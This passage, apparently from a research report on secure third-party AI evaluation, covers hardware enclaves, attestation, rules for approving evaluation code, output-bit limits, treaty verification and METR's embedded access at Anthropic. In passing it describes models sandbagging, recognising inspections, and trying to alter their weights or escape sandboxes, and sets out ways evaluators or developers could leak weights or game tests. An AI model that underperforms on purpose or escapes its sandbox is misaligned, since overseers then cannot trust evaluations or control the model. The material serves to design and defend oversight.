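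Without hooks, the overhead depends on the software. Verma and Drean found overheads from about 1%, with software NVIDIA had adapted for enclaves, to over 100%, with ordinary vLLM handling few requests at a time. Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, so it has an interest in low overheads, but some of these are high.

### Fine-tuning and larger models

Enclaves can also run training. Verma and Drean fine-tuned two open models on machines with eight GPUs each, first with LoRA adapters and then by training all the weights.

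| Model | Loss of speed, LoRA | Loss of speed, all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 21.0% |

For Gemma, a training run that normally took ten hours would take about 14.8 hours in the enclave with LoRA and 12.2 hours when training all the weights. LoRA slows down more because it does less arithmetic in each step, while the communication overhead stays much the same. Each configuration was run only once with the enclave and once without, so small differences between these figures may not mean much.

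These delays are acceptable for recovering a hidden ability, which may take only one demonstration. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that their method for recording compression could also cover fine-tuning. An evaluator could then use the attestation to show that the fine-tuned model came from the original weights, and that nobody had swapped in a model that learns more slowly.

Simulating an attacker with a budget of millions of dollars would be harder, because it would need many machines working together. Nobody has publicly shown an outside evaluator doing that with a closed model in enclaves.

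Even running the largest models is difficult. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights would need at least 13 such GPUs, but one machine usually holds eight. GPUs with more memory help, and Verma and Drean ran the very large open model Kimi K2.6 on one machine with eight B300s. Trask and colleagues still list clusters of machines as future work.

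Splitting a model across several GPUs creates new places to spy on it. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 and H200, don't encrypt the data travelling between them, even in protected mode. Pour Demain used Hopper GPUs for its test with GLM-5.1, which did no harm because the model's weights are public. A developer with a secret model would have to consider whether someone could tap the connections. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt this data.

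Even with encryption, an observer might learn something about a model's design from when its GPUs communicate. The 2024 pilot team wanted more research on this kind of leak before anyone used large clusters.

### How far to trust the hardware and software

Trask and colleagues write that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, disagrees. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) concludes that the technology isn't secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It also points to the lack of security certifications and of mature software that ties attestation to the release of secrets. ANSSI still considers enclaves a valuable extra layer of defence and recommends using them on dedicated machines instead of machines shared with strangers.

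ANSSI's view seems more realistic, because researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves without the manufacturer's help. Schnabl and colleagues cite several kinds of attack. In some, the attacker infers secrets from side effects such as timing. In memory aliasing, the attacker makes two addresses refer to the same physical memory and uses one to tamper with data protected at the other. In the worst case, an attacker who stole a chip's signing key could forge a report from an enclave that didn't exist, and the developer would send its weights straight to the attacker.

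Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. The attestation report includes the firmware version, so a developer can refuse to send anything to a machine with outdated firmware. This protects only against flaws that somebody has already found and fixed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's protected mode, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, which makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws.

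Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which attestation to trust. But this makes secrets less safe, since one broken enclave is enough to leak them. Suppose there are three systems and each has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that all three are broken, so that every result could be false, is tiny:

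$$0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$$

The chance that at least one is broken and leaks the weights is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

A developer with valuable weights would probably prefer to use one system and choose it carefully.

The risks depend on who runs the machines. If the evaluation runs in the developer's own data centre, the enclave creates little new risk for the weights, which are already there, but the developer has physical access to the machines holding the evaluator's tests, which it shouldn't see. If the evaluator runs the machines, the weights are exposed to the evaluator's staff and to anyone who breaks in. Since the weights are usually worth far more than the tests, it generally makes sense for the developer to host the evaluation, or for both sides to use a cloud company they trust.

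Ordinary programming mistakes can also defeat the protection. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that uses enclaves to process WhatsApp users' data. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight severe ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after the enclave had been measured, so a malicious Meta employee could have used those files to make the enclave run harmful code without changing the measurement.

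The same weakness affects a more speculative use of enclaves. Trask and colleagues suggest that if a model under test tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt at once. That would be very useful, given the escapes of 2026. But the hash is normally computed as software loads, so it wouldn't change if a running program altered memory. The enclave would need additional software to keep checking for changes, and would have to protect that software from the model.

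### Is it the model customers use?

Attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights, as McCann-Sayles and Verma write, but only if the auditors already know the correct hash. An enclave can prove that it loaded weights with a particular hash, but it can't prove that the developer sells the model with that hash. A developer could still load a better-behaved version for the test.

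Schnabl and colleagues solve this by running both the audit and the customer service in enclaves. The audit enclave publishes a signed record in a public log, containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the tests and the result. When the developer later starts the customer service in another enclave, that enclave hashes the weights it has received and stops if the hash differs from the one in the log. Each customer can get a signed proof that an answer came from the audited weights. The technical report on the Gemini pilot describes no such link to Google's public service.

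This method proves that the weights are identical, but a model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, tools and safety filters, so the measured software would have to include these too. Every update changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model weekly would need a new audit each week or a rule about which changes are small enough to ignore.

The larger obstacle is that developers would have to serve their customers from enclaves. They may eventually do this anyway, for security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a report by the research organisation RAND strongly recommends using enclaves to protect the weights of dangerous models against the most capable attackers, including governments. A developer that followed this advice would already have most of the hardware it needed to prove which model it was running.

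## Deciding which evaluation code may run

Attestation shows which program ran in an enclave, but the developer and the evaluator still have to decide whether to allow that program. The decision is fairly easy when the evaluation is a fixed set of questions. The evaluator writes a short program that sends each question to the model, compares the answer with a key and adds up the score. Both sides can read the program in an afternoon, and its hash lets them check later that nobody changed it. The questions can stay in a separate encrypted file that the developer never sees.

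Fine-tuning and studying internals are harder to approve in advance because the next step usually depends on the last result. An evaluator might train a model on one maths solution, see no improvement, and wonder whether the model is hiding only its hacking ability. In the sandbagging game, the blue team wrongly cleared Oak because it had trained the model on the wrong tasks. A plan that covered only those tasks would have guaranteed the same mistake. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need white-box access, including steering, to counter evaluation awareness. Steering takes a lot of trial and error to find a layer and a strength that work.

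The parties could approve each step as it comes. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that in the 2024 pilot with GPT-2, each side could approve or deny every computation. But if each approval took one working day, an evaluator with 20 working days could take at most 20 steps.

Reviewing the code can also reveal the test. The code for a deception probe, for example, shows which layers the evaluators consider informative and what result they count as a sign of deception.

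No program can inspect arbitrary evaluation code and always decide correctly whether it is safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that no procedure can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a certain property, unless every program has that property or none does. For example, if someone takes a program that outputs nothing and adds a final line that copies the model's weights into the results, the new program leaks the weights only if the original one finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can always tell whether a program will finish. People can still prove that particular programs are safe, and they can write code in a restricted form that makes the proof easy. A checker can also reject everything it can't verify, but it will then reject some harmless code.

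The developer and evaluator therefore need to choose what to approve. They could approve an exact script, a set of operations, any code that runs in a sandbox, any code whose output is limited, or a reviewer who decides for them.

### An exact script

The narrowest kind of approval covers one exact program. Sun and Choi's *ManaTEE* describes an open-source system that began at TikTok and works this way. The parties agree on an evaluation script and load it into an enclave with the model. The enclave returns the results in a signed package that includes hashes of the script and the model. PySyft, the software from the Gemini pilot, can attach rules to each piece of code. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes input rules, such as requiring an exact match to a named dataset, and output rules.

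Any script that returns results could hide part of the model in them, so Sun and Choi go too far when they write that even a malicious script couldn't take the model out of the enclave. An evaluator might also write a script that looks harmless but carries out instructions from its encrypted data file. The developer would then have approved a fixed script without knowing what it would do. To prevent this, the reviewer should check that the script treats the file only as questions and answers.

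The developer can abuse this arrangement by studying the script and preparing the model for it, or by raising objections until the evaluator runs out of time. To keep the test hidden from the developer, Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor share the code and data only with a regulator. The code runs in a sandbox and outputs a single aggregated result. The developer then has to rely on the regulator's review and on the small size of the result.

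### A restricted set of operations

The parties can instead agree on a list of permitted operations and let the evaluator combine them freely. NNsight's operation graphs work roughly like this. Trask and colleagues use the same idea to let each side hide parts of its code from the other.

They argue that a secret program consists mostly of calls to public functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. Anyone can inspect those functions and confirm that they don't send data over a network. A developer can therefore redact the sensitive parts of its code, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted parts use only functions on the approved list. The evaluator learns that the hidden code can't send the evaluation questions anywhere, but doesn't learn how the model works. The evaluator can redact its own analysis in the same way. The Gemini pilot did not achieve this because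 of Google's proprietary code.

A program can use only operations from an approved list and still be unsafe. As the NDIF example showed, a user who can set the input of one part of a model and read its output can copy the weights with ordinary arithmetic. The list therefore has to restrict where an evaluator's code can read and write, as well as which functions it can call.

The check shows only that the developer's hidden code doesn't communicate with the outside. Code made entirely of comparisons and additions could still recognise a test question and replace the model's answer with a safer one. An evaluator who suspects this could ask a neutral engineer to read the hidden parts.

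### Any code inside a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a program can reach, so one party can let another party's program run without knowing what it does internally. In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) put each party's code in its own sandbox within a shared enclave. They had in mind organisations such as hospitals that want to combine private data, but a developer and an evaluator have much the same problem.

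The parties first write a document called a Commitment Manifest. It lists who is taking part, which programs and data each of them will supply, which programs may exchange data, and who receives each output. The system then works in three stages:

1. One party sends the manifest to the enclave, which locks it. Nobody can change it afterwards without starting again.
2. Each party checks the attestation and the signed manifest, then sends its code and data. The enclave holds each program in quarantine and rejects it if it requests access that the manifest doesn't allow, such as reading a file.
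3. Once everything has arrived, the enclave connects the programs as the manifest describes, runs them, and gives each party only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it.

In an AI evaluation, the manifest could let the evaluator's program send prompts to the developer's program and write scores to one file. It could also give the evaluator white-box access by including a channel for activations.

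The extra protection didn't slow the prototype much on one relevant task, recognising handwritten digits. This took 2.40 seconds on an ordinary virtual machine and 2.75 seconds (14% longer) with both the enclave and the sandbox. Looking up random database records took about twice as long with the protection as without it. These tests used an ordinary processor, so they don't show how well the method would work for a large language model on GPUs.

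Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that their system controls access but not the flow of information, so a malicious program with permission to write scores can encode secrets in them. They suggest adding a filter that checks outputs before release. The developer could also supply a program that only appears to run the model, and the sandbox would treat it like any other program. The manifest should therefore include the hash of the weights, and someone the evaluator trusts should review the code that loads them.

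### Any code with a limit on its output

The parties can also leave the code alone and limit how much information leaves the enclave. If an evaluation can end in $N$ different outputs, it reveals at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Several evaluations together reveal at most

$$B = \sum_i \log_2 N_i$$

If evaluation code can return only a one-bit, yes-or-no answer each week, it can reveal at most 52 bits in a year. This limit holds whatever the code does, so it protects the developer even if its reviewers miss something. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* includes a controlled exit for the same reason.

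The limit works only if the parties count everything an outsider can observe. A program could leak information through its error messages, running time or number of crashes. The simplest precaution is to release a result of a fixed size at a fixed time, whatever happens during the run. The limit also has to cover all of an evaluator's runs together, or the evaluator could extract a large secret in small pieces.

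Evaluators can still use the output they are allowed to extract the most valuable secrets, since a password fits in a few hundred bits. A developer can also abuse the output limit, by insisting on one so small that the evaluator can't tell a well-behaved model from a program that failed to run.

The limit also makes it hard for people to explore, because everything they see on a screen has left the enclave. An AI investigator inside the enclave could explore for them and return only its conclusion. AuditBench used such an investigator, though without an enclave. If the investigator had to choose one of the benchmark's 14 hidden behaviours, its answer would be less than four bits. But the investigator often missed the behaviour even with its best tool, and nobody could write a complete list of the possible flaws in a real model.

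### A trusted reviewer

Finally, both sides can show their secrets to a reviewer who approves the code and checks the results. A human reviewer with the right experience could approve an unexpected next step in minutes and read transcripts that neither side wants to release. The reviewer might work for a regulator or an independent laboratory.

Both sides then depend on one person's honesty and skill. The developer might offer the reviewer a job, or the evaluator might hide a leak in code too complicated for the reviewer to understand. A reviewer who works on several companies' models will also remember what they saw, and few people have the technical knowledge to do the work well.

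A 2026 proposal called an "auditor in a box" gives the job to an open-weight language model in an enclave. The two sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, the code and prompts to run, and the permitted outputs. They then send their secrets to the enclave, where the model reads them and answers the agreed questions. Unlike a person, the model keeps no memory of the secrets once the enclave shuts down. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a similar protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a model reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits.

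Both sides can inspect an open-weight model before they trust it, but they can also practise deceiving it. A dishonest developer could run its own copy and try thousands of hidden instructions until one reliably made the reviewer approve its files. A closed model would be harder to practise on, but both sides would have to trust whoever controls it. The reviewer will also make mistakes even when nobody is trying to deceive it, so the parties need a way to appeal. The enclave should keep a record of appeals, because someone who keeps submitting slightly different evidence may be searching for a version that the model wrongly accepts.

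The table shows how much freedom each kind of approval gives the evaluator.

| What the parties approve | What the evaluator can change without asking again | Evaluations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| An exact script | Nothing | Question sets, fixed attacks and a known fine-tuning recipe |
| A set of operations | The order and combination of operations | Probes, steering and gradient searches, if the list includes what they need |
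| Any code in a sandbox | The program, but not what it can reach | Any automated method, with the access to the model that the manifest grants |
| Any code with an output limit | All of the code | Any automated method whose findings fit within the limit |
| A reviewer | Whatever the reviewer allows | Open-ended investigations, including ones in which people read transcripts |

The parties can combine these methods. A sandbox with an output limit protects the developer better than either does alone, because the sandbox blocks unexpected routes out and the limit restricts what can leave by the permitted one. A reviewer can then concentrate on a few important questions, such as whether the developer's program really runs the model.

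### Developing the code on a stand-in

Most evaluation code doesn't work the first time, and evaluators can't easily debug a program on a model they aren't allowed to see. They can first develop the code on a stand-in, such as an open model or fake data with the same format, and change it as often as they like. Then they freeze the code, both sides approve it, and it runs on the real model. ManaTEE's signed package is useful at this second stage because it shows that nobody changed the code after approval.

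Trask and colleagues propose that the developer supply a mock model with the same interface as the real one. The evaluator can then check whether its program runs, without learning anything about the weights.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tried the two-stage method with OpenMined on training data instead of a model. The evaluator wanted to know whether a private dataset contained information about three biological agents, all fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. It wrote a search program using mock data, which EleutherAI reviewed and then ran on more than 200,000 real documents. The program flagged about 60 documents, and EleutherAI inspected them and released only a summary.

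The program ran successfully, but its accuracy varied. When it searched for "subtilis", a soil bacterium, 79% of the documents it flagged were relevant, compared with only 11% for "RSV", a respiratory virus. The organisers could measure this because they knew which documents were relevant, which a real evaluator wouldn't. Mock data can show that a program runs without showing that its results are correct. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators must check the accuracy of their methods independently before running them remotely.

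Fine-tuning has the same problem. A learning rate (the size of each training step) that works on a small open model may fail on a much larger one, and the evaluator could mistake the failed training for a lack of ability in the model. The developer could provide a better stand-in, such as a smaller model from the same family. Inside the enclave, the frozen code could also try several learning rates and choose the one that gives the best results on a separate set of questions.

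Besides improving security, freezing the code helps protect the developer from selective reporting. An evaluator who can run unlimited analyses might try 50 and report only the most alarming results. With frozen code, both sides know in advance which results will count.

Few organisations have tried any of this with a secret model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what has been built. Trask and colleagues expect standard procedures to eventually remove most of the human work. Standard approval documents would be a good first step.

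### An approval document for a fine-tuning test

Suppose an evaluator plans to train a model on a few good answers to find out whether it is hiding an ability. The document below uses invented numbers, and its approval covers a recipe, not any particular set of questions.

| Item | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Base model | The hash of the developer's weights, and the hash of an open model for comparison |
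| Data | A commitment to 512 demonstrations and 200 test questions, which the developer doesn't see |
| Loss | The average of $-\log p$ over the tokens of each demonstration's answer, and no other formula |
| Training | At most 1,000 steps in each run |
| Runs | 50, from five amounts of training (0, 1, 8, 64 and 512 demonstrations), two models and five repeats |
| Tuned weights | Kept inside the enclave and deleted after each run |
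| Results | 200 pass-or-fail scores for each run, released together at a fixed time |
| Other outputs | None, including text, logs and error messages |

The commitment prevents the evaluator from changing the data after seeing the results. A plain hash of the data wouldn't hide it well enough. If the developer guessed that the questions came from a certain public benchmark, it could compute that benchmark's hash and compare the two. The evaluator therefore adds a long random number $r$ to the data $D$ before computing the hash:

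$$c = H(r \,\|\, D)$$

The evaluator gives the developer $c$ and keeps $r$ secret. The enclave receives $r$ and $D$ and starts only if they produce $c$.

The step limit restricts both the cost and how much the model can learn. A limit too low for the training to work can protect a dishonest developer, so the evaluator should use the stand-in to find out how many steps the training needs. Deletion is easy to verify if the tuned weights never leave the enclave, because both sides have approved the code that deletes them.

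Each pass-or-fail score is one bit, so the results contain at most

$$200 \times 50 = 10{,}000 \text{ bits} = 1{,}250 \text{ bytes}$$

At 1,250 bytes per evaluation, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights through these scores would take 800 million evaluations. A single evaluation could still leak a smaller secret, since 1,250 bytes can hold about 200 words of English.

The parties could reduce this further by releasing only the number of passes in each run. There are 201 possible totals, from 0 to 200, so 50 runs would reveal at most

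$$50 \times \log_2 201 \approx 383 \text{ bits}$$

or about 48 bytes. The evaluator could still plot how quickly each model improved, but it couldn't see whether the model kept failing the same questions, which might be a sign of deliberate mistakes.

With this recipe, an evaluator can't simply write secrets into the scores, because the approved code sets each score by marking an answer. It would have to ask questions whose answers are themselves secret. For example, it might train the model to repeat text from memory and then test whether it knew certain private documents. A neutral reviewer could look for this by reading a random sample of the questions. If 10 of the 200 were improper and the reviewer read 20, the chance of finding at least one would be

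$$1 - \binom{190}{20} \Big/ \binom{200}{20} \approx 66\%$$

An evaluator with a reputation to protect probably wouldn't take that risk.

Suppose the model's maths doesn't improve and the evaluator wants to try hacking exercises. Under the document as written, the evaluator would need a new approval. The parties could avoid this by allowing up to five datasets, each with its own commitment and the same loss, step limit and number of runs. They would need to raise the total limit to 50,000 bits, or keep it at 10,000 by releasing fewer scores from each run. The evaluator could then choose each dataset after seeing the previous results, without another code review. With more time, the blue team in the sandbagging game could have used this freedom with Oak.

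### What changes if the evaluator asks for activations

Suppose the evaluator also wants the activations from one layer at the end of each answer. If the layer has a width of 8,000 and each number takes 16 bits, every one-bit score now comes with

$$8{,}000 \times 16 = 128{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

of activations. Over the whole evaluation, the output grows from 10,000 bits to about 1.28 billion, or 160 megabytes. That is still far smaller than the model, but it has room for almost any other secret. A limit designed for scores no longer makes sense.

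The activations should therefore stay in the enclave, and the document has to specify which layers and tokens the code may read, how the code will train the probe, and which examples it will use to check the probe's accuracy. If the probe returns one yes-or-no verdict for each answer, it adds at most another 10,000 bits. The code can also compare all 60 layers and report the best one in fewer than six bits.

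This works when the evaluator knows what to ask. It is much less useful for a sparse autoencoder, because somebody has to interpret the features, and an AI model inside the enclave might not label them reliably. The parties could instead let the evaluator's staff examine the activations in a secure room and take out only a short report, but they would then be relying on trusted people rather than a strict limit.

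Steering raises a similar problem, since the evaluator has to check whether the model is still writing sensibly. Two hundred answers of 2,000 characters each would come to about 400 kilobytes of text, or 320 times the size of all the pass-or-fail scores. The text itself may not be much of a secret, because the developer sells text from the model every day, but code with access to the weights could hide something in it. A sandbox could reduce this risk by putting the steering in one program, which the developer reviews, and the analysis of the text in another, which has no access to the weights.

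The developer's review becomes more demanding as access gets deeper. A fine-tuning recipe can fit on a page and work for hundreds of tests, but an interpretability study may need a new method halfway through. For such a study, it makes more sense for the parties to approve a set of operations and a reviewer than to fix everything in advance.

### Agreements between rival states

Companies and evaluators can usually rely on contracts, courts and reputations, but two rival governments often can't. If they agreed not to build certain kinds of AI, each would want to test the other's models and would suspect the other of using its tests to spy.

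*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that enclaves could help by running only code that both governments have approved. It identifies three difficulties: testing the right model, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that work. It warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states and that the science of evaluation is still early.

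*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding guarded hardware to AI chips. The hardware could confirm that an evaluation used the right model and reveal only the final result. It could also prove that certain automated tests ran at regular intervals during training, making it harder for a state to prepare a special version of the model for inspection. The test questions would also stay secret.

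Researchers disagree about whether rival states could trust such hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the technology behind enclaves as potentially highly applicable. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks researchers should give up on chips that both states trust. He points out that arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics for nuclear inspections and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

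In Cankaya's design, at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, sit in a guarded room in the inspected state's data centre. They all receive the same inputs and do the same calculation, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. No state has to trust another's computer, because a rigged computer can't release a result on its own. It can still leak one bit each time it forces a disagreement, so the states would have to limit how many faults they tolerate.

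Deep access puts a lot of strain on this arrangement. Cankaya writes that even a leak of fewer than ten bits to the inspecting state could matter, so the 10,000 bits in the fine-tuning example would be far too many. The computers would also have to match exactly on every score. Different chips can round numbers slightly differently, and a tiny difference sometimes changes an answer. If two systems had only a 0.01% chance of disagreeing on each score, the chance of at least one disagreement would be

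$$1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

Cankaya believes the systems could reproduce the arithmetic exactly if the inspected state recorded details such as its hardware, its software and how many requests it processed together. He has demonstrated this with a small open model, but fine-tuning would require the same precision at every training step.

Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. These proofs are still very slow to produce. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens of text. If each of the 10,000 scores needed one such pass, the proofs would take about 93 days on that GPU, not counting the training.

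The nuclear precedents suggest a more modest approach. One system, CIVET, analyses radiation from a warhead on simple hardware and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. This approach is harder to apply to AI. A warhead can't recognise an inspection and behave differently, as an AI model might, and physicists know what they are measuring. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for a dangerous AI model, and inspectors are unlikely to discover one if they can't explore.

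States could still use a fixed fine-tuning recipe to check for a particular ability, such as building a working exploit. The computers would do all 50 runs and report only whether any score had passed an agreed threshold. The recipe should also include a model that is known to have a hidden ability, so that failed training doesn't look like a safe result. The three possible answers would then be "above the threshold", "below the threshold" and "the check failed", which together reveal at most

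$$\log_2 3 \approx 1.6 \text{ bits}$$

That might be few enough for Cankaya's standard, if the states ran the test rarely. They would have to agree on the ability, the training examples and the threshold beforehand, so each would know roughly what to hide. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access, such as inspectors visiting data centres, can often replace technology that isn't ready. The states would probably also need people on site for any investigation that can't be written down in advance.

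## Evaluators inside the company and what the law requires

A developer can also approve the evaluator instead of the evaluator's code. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices and on a company computer, with access close to an employee's. They can read a document, talk to its author and change plans the same day. This suits investigations that nobody can specify in advance, such as finding out why a model began to misbehave halfway through training.

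The main drawback for the developer is that it can no longer strictly limit what information leaves the building. An enclave can limit its output to 1,250 bytes, but evaluators remember what they saw. Developers therefore rely on choosing who comes in, restricting which systems those people can open, and keeping the right to redact their reports. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

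Both companies' chief executives promised in September 2026 to let evaluators in. The arrangements they have made since then differ a great deal.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The table follows NDTV's account.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
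| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic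 grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

According to NDTV, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture. UA.News instead describes these as things Anthropic can remove from METR's reports. The difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the architecture can take it into account even without publishing it.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing permanent inspectors in large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

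### Whether METR can fine-tune models or see their internals

The reported terms mention neither fine-tuning nor activations. METR might have access to both, since Anthropic's own staff steer models and read their internal states, but the risk assessment teams may not have all the interpretability researchers' tools.

Because architecture is excluded, Anthropic is unlikely to give METR unrestricted access to activations, which would reveal a model's width and number of layers. Anthropic could instead let METR train probes and steer models through tools that hide the raw activations. It could also offer fine-tuning as a remote service, which wouldn't reveal the architecture.

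METR may therefore have extensive access to the company but limited access to the model's internals. The difference matters because evaluators can't learn from staff interviews whether a model is sandbagging, or from probes whether managers ignored a warning.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 by ARC, the organisation from which METR grew. ARC said it would need to test the final version of the model and do "its own fine-tuning" before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities. In October 2026, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee, including training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An evaluator with the training code, the weights and enough computing power could fine-tune a model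 in any way the developer can.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. METR did the work between 12 August and 29 October, mostly before the October announcement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment was separate from the embedded evaluator programme, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment is still the most detailed public example of what outsiders can learn with deep access to a leading AI company.

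METR's own summary of its access appears in a commentary by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR could examine:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the answers used for grading
- figures on training compute and on improvements in the efficiency of algorithms
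- internal surveys, documents and analyses about how much AI was helping staff
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a range of topics agreed beforehand

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain about this estimate and said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and thought most of the acceleration probably came from using AI.

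Someone outside the company couldn't have established this. thezvi points out that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could still fit a single jump in progress, with the old rate continuing otherwise. The scores of unreleased models ruled that out. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate from the same kind of test scores was 1.9, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

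METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Findings like this justify letting outside evaluators into the company, because readers of the public report could not have discovered the problem.

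None of the evidence on METR's list required fine-tuning a model or reading its activations. The assessment depended on outside-the-box information, such as documents, test results and staff knowledge. It shows how valuable such information can be, but we can't infer from it how well embedded evaluators could test a model for sandbagging or a hidden objective.

The assessment also depended heavily on what Anthropic chose to supply. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as saying that its "pipeline of information was relatively narrow" and that Anthropic had denied a small number of its requests. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the results. They were probably the best people to ask, but an evaluator who gets most of the evidence through two people can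 easily miss what neither of them thinks is important.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times when it received more detailed information. An evaluator who had left a few weeks earlier might have published a different conclusion.

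### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR said Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, and some of them did. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

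McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the evidence was commercially sensitive and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

This is a reasonable argument about the most sensitive evidence. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, a detailed public explanation would probably lead other companies to speed up too. But a second group of evaluators could check METR's reading of the evidence by reviewing the full report under the same confidentiality rules. thezvi suggests that Congress should ask for the report, by subpoena if necessary.

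A second opinion would be particularly useful here because the evidence was hard to interpret. Infobae reports that researchers at both METR and Anthropic had doubts about what it meant. Those researchers had seen all the evidence, while a reader who has seen only their conclusions can do little except decide whether to trust them.

METR's record gives some reason to trust it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and said it didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It objected to the size and wording of a staff survey, among other problems. When reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This arrangement can be a good compromise because the public learns whether a trusted reader thinks the redactions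 are reasonable.

The October terms for METR's embedded staff are better than those for the November report because Anthropic can now redact only defined categories of information, where before it could redact anything non-public. If these categories are limited to customer data, privileged information and architecture, they wouldn't obviously cover staff surveys or figures on training compute. METR's first report under the new terms will show how narrowly Anthropic interprets these categories.

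### Who controls the findings

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two unnamed people familiar with the talks said, according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

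Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve the full text of reports. It routinely redacts confidential information, and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

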